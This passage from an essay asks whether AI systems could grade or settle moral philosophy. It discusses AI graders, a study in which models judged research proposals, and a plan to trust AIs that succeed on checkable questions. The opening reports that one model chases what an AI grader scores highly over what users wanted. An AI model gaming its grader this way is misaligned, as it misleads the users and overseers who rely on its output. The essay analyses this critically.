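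AIs may also learn to please their graders. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). A proof checker would reject a mathematical argument that was impressive but invalid, whereas a grader might give a high score to a moral argument with the same flaw.

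Making premises explicit would help graders somewhat. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura, which records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion. It can also check formal versions of arguments with Lean. A grader could then see whether two AIs disagreed because one had reasoned badly or because they had started from different premises.

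Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, so that better grading would never favour either, but replies that enough skill in philosophy may reveal which moral theories are true, just as enough skill in biology lets people see that evolution is true. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if philosophical skill were only a matter of consistency and clear argument, we could not explain how people know as much philosophy as they do. This second reply should persuade anyone who already thinks philosophers have found some substantive moral truths, because the initial graders would then have some truths to pass on, but a sceptic about moral knowledge would deny that they have any.

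### How well AIs judge research proposals

Current AIs would probably make poor graders, judging by a test from another field with no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and ten researchers with experience in the field had scored them from 1 to 5.

The researchers' first opinions were almost useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 comparisons. They estimate that other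 experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test does not reliably show which model is best. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Opus 5 also had the highest score on Cooper and colleagues' index, so a model can apparently reason well about philosophy and still be poor at predicting which research proposals experts prefer.

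The models also had biases that repeated grading could amplify. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

These results may understate how well AIs could grade moral philosophy. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 reasoned briefly and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning, so even more might help further. Some of the researchers' preferences could also be wrong, in which case a model would lose marks for correct answers.

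In another respect, ethics is harder. Somebody could carry out two research proposals and see which one produced something useful, and experienced researchers have learned from such results. Moral philosophers have no such experience. The method of choosing the 92 pairs would also work badly for disputed moral questions. If researchers kept only the questions on which experts were confident and tended to agree, they would keep the one about torturing people for fun and might well lose the one about hens.

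About 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work. Another 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A careful AI grader could prevent the misreadings and might settle many of the factual disputes. Disagreements about weight are more like Ross's problem of deciding which duty matters more, and a grader would need a further reason to prefer one answer.

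### Trusting whatever works on checkable questions

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that relies less on graders. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs by different rules. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, for example, and another might strongly prefer simple theories. Developers would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the most successful ones on questions that nobody can check.

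These tests can't distinguish between rules that differ only where nobody can check. Suppose two AIs both follow observation and proof wherever these settle a question. Where they don't, the first AI accepts the simplest principle, which it takes to be that we should produce as much happiness as possible. The second accepts the verdict that most people give on the particular case. They might perform as follows:

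| | Simplest principle | Common verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weather forecasts, out of 1,000 | 930 | 930 |
| Correct proofs, out of 1,000 | 980 | 980 |
| Push one man off a bridge to save five? | Yes | No |
| Secretly kill one patient to save five? | Yes | No |
| Prefer two trillion lives barely worth living to ten billion very happy ones? | Yes | No |

If two AIs tie on every checkable question but disagree on every moral one, their scores are equally likely whichever of them is right about ethics. The scores are therefore no evidence about which AI to trust on moral questions.

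Shulman could reply that developers should test rules that apply to every subject, such as a preference for simple theories. An AI that invents a separate explanation for every wet afternoon in ten years of weather records will mistake chance for a pattern and forecast badly. Testing forecasts would show how strongly an AI should prefer simple theories when it forecasts the weather.

The same preference for simple theories would suit ethics if moral intuitions were like weather records, accurate on the whole but full of random errors. The AI would then be right to dismiss an intuition that spoiled an otherwise simple theory. But Ross would say that morality is complicated and that the AI had discarded some of the truth. Success at forecasting can't settle that dispute, because it only shows how to learn from weather records and doesn't show whether moral intuitions are records of anything.

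AI research gives some reason to doubt that success on questions that can be checked carries over to moral questions that cannot. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of research proposals that differed only in a flaw the team had planted in one of them. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder proposal 77.9% of the time, but it was near chance at matching the researchers' preferences in *TASTE*. The tests differ in other ways too, but a model that can find a definite flaw may still be poor at judging which research is worth doing, and perhaps also at judging what matters morally.

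Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, which good rules for reasoning might not provide, but replies that the training which produces a superintelligence might give it generally accurate intuitions, because it would lack many human biases. That is most plausible for mistakes like the one about the birds. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if the best methods from every other subject can't give us good philosophical answers, it is hard to see how we could ever be confident that we had them. This is a reason to prefer Shulman's plan to its rivals, but it could equally be a reason to remain uncertain.

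Developers could also combine the proposals and trust the answers on which they agree, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends. Like agreement among AIs, this agreement would be stronger evidence if the answers were more independent. All three proposals would probably begin with models trained on human writing, so if most of that writing is wrong about hens, they could all produce the same mistake.
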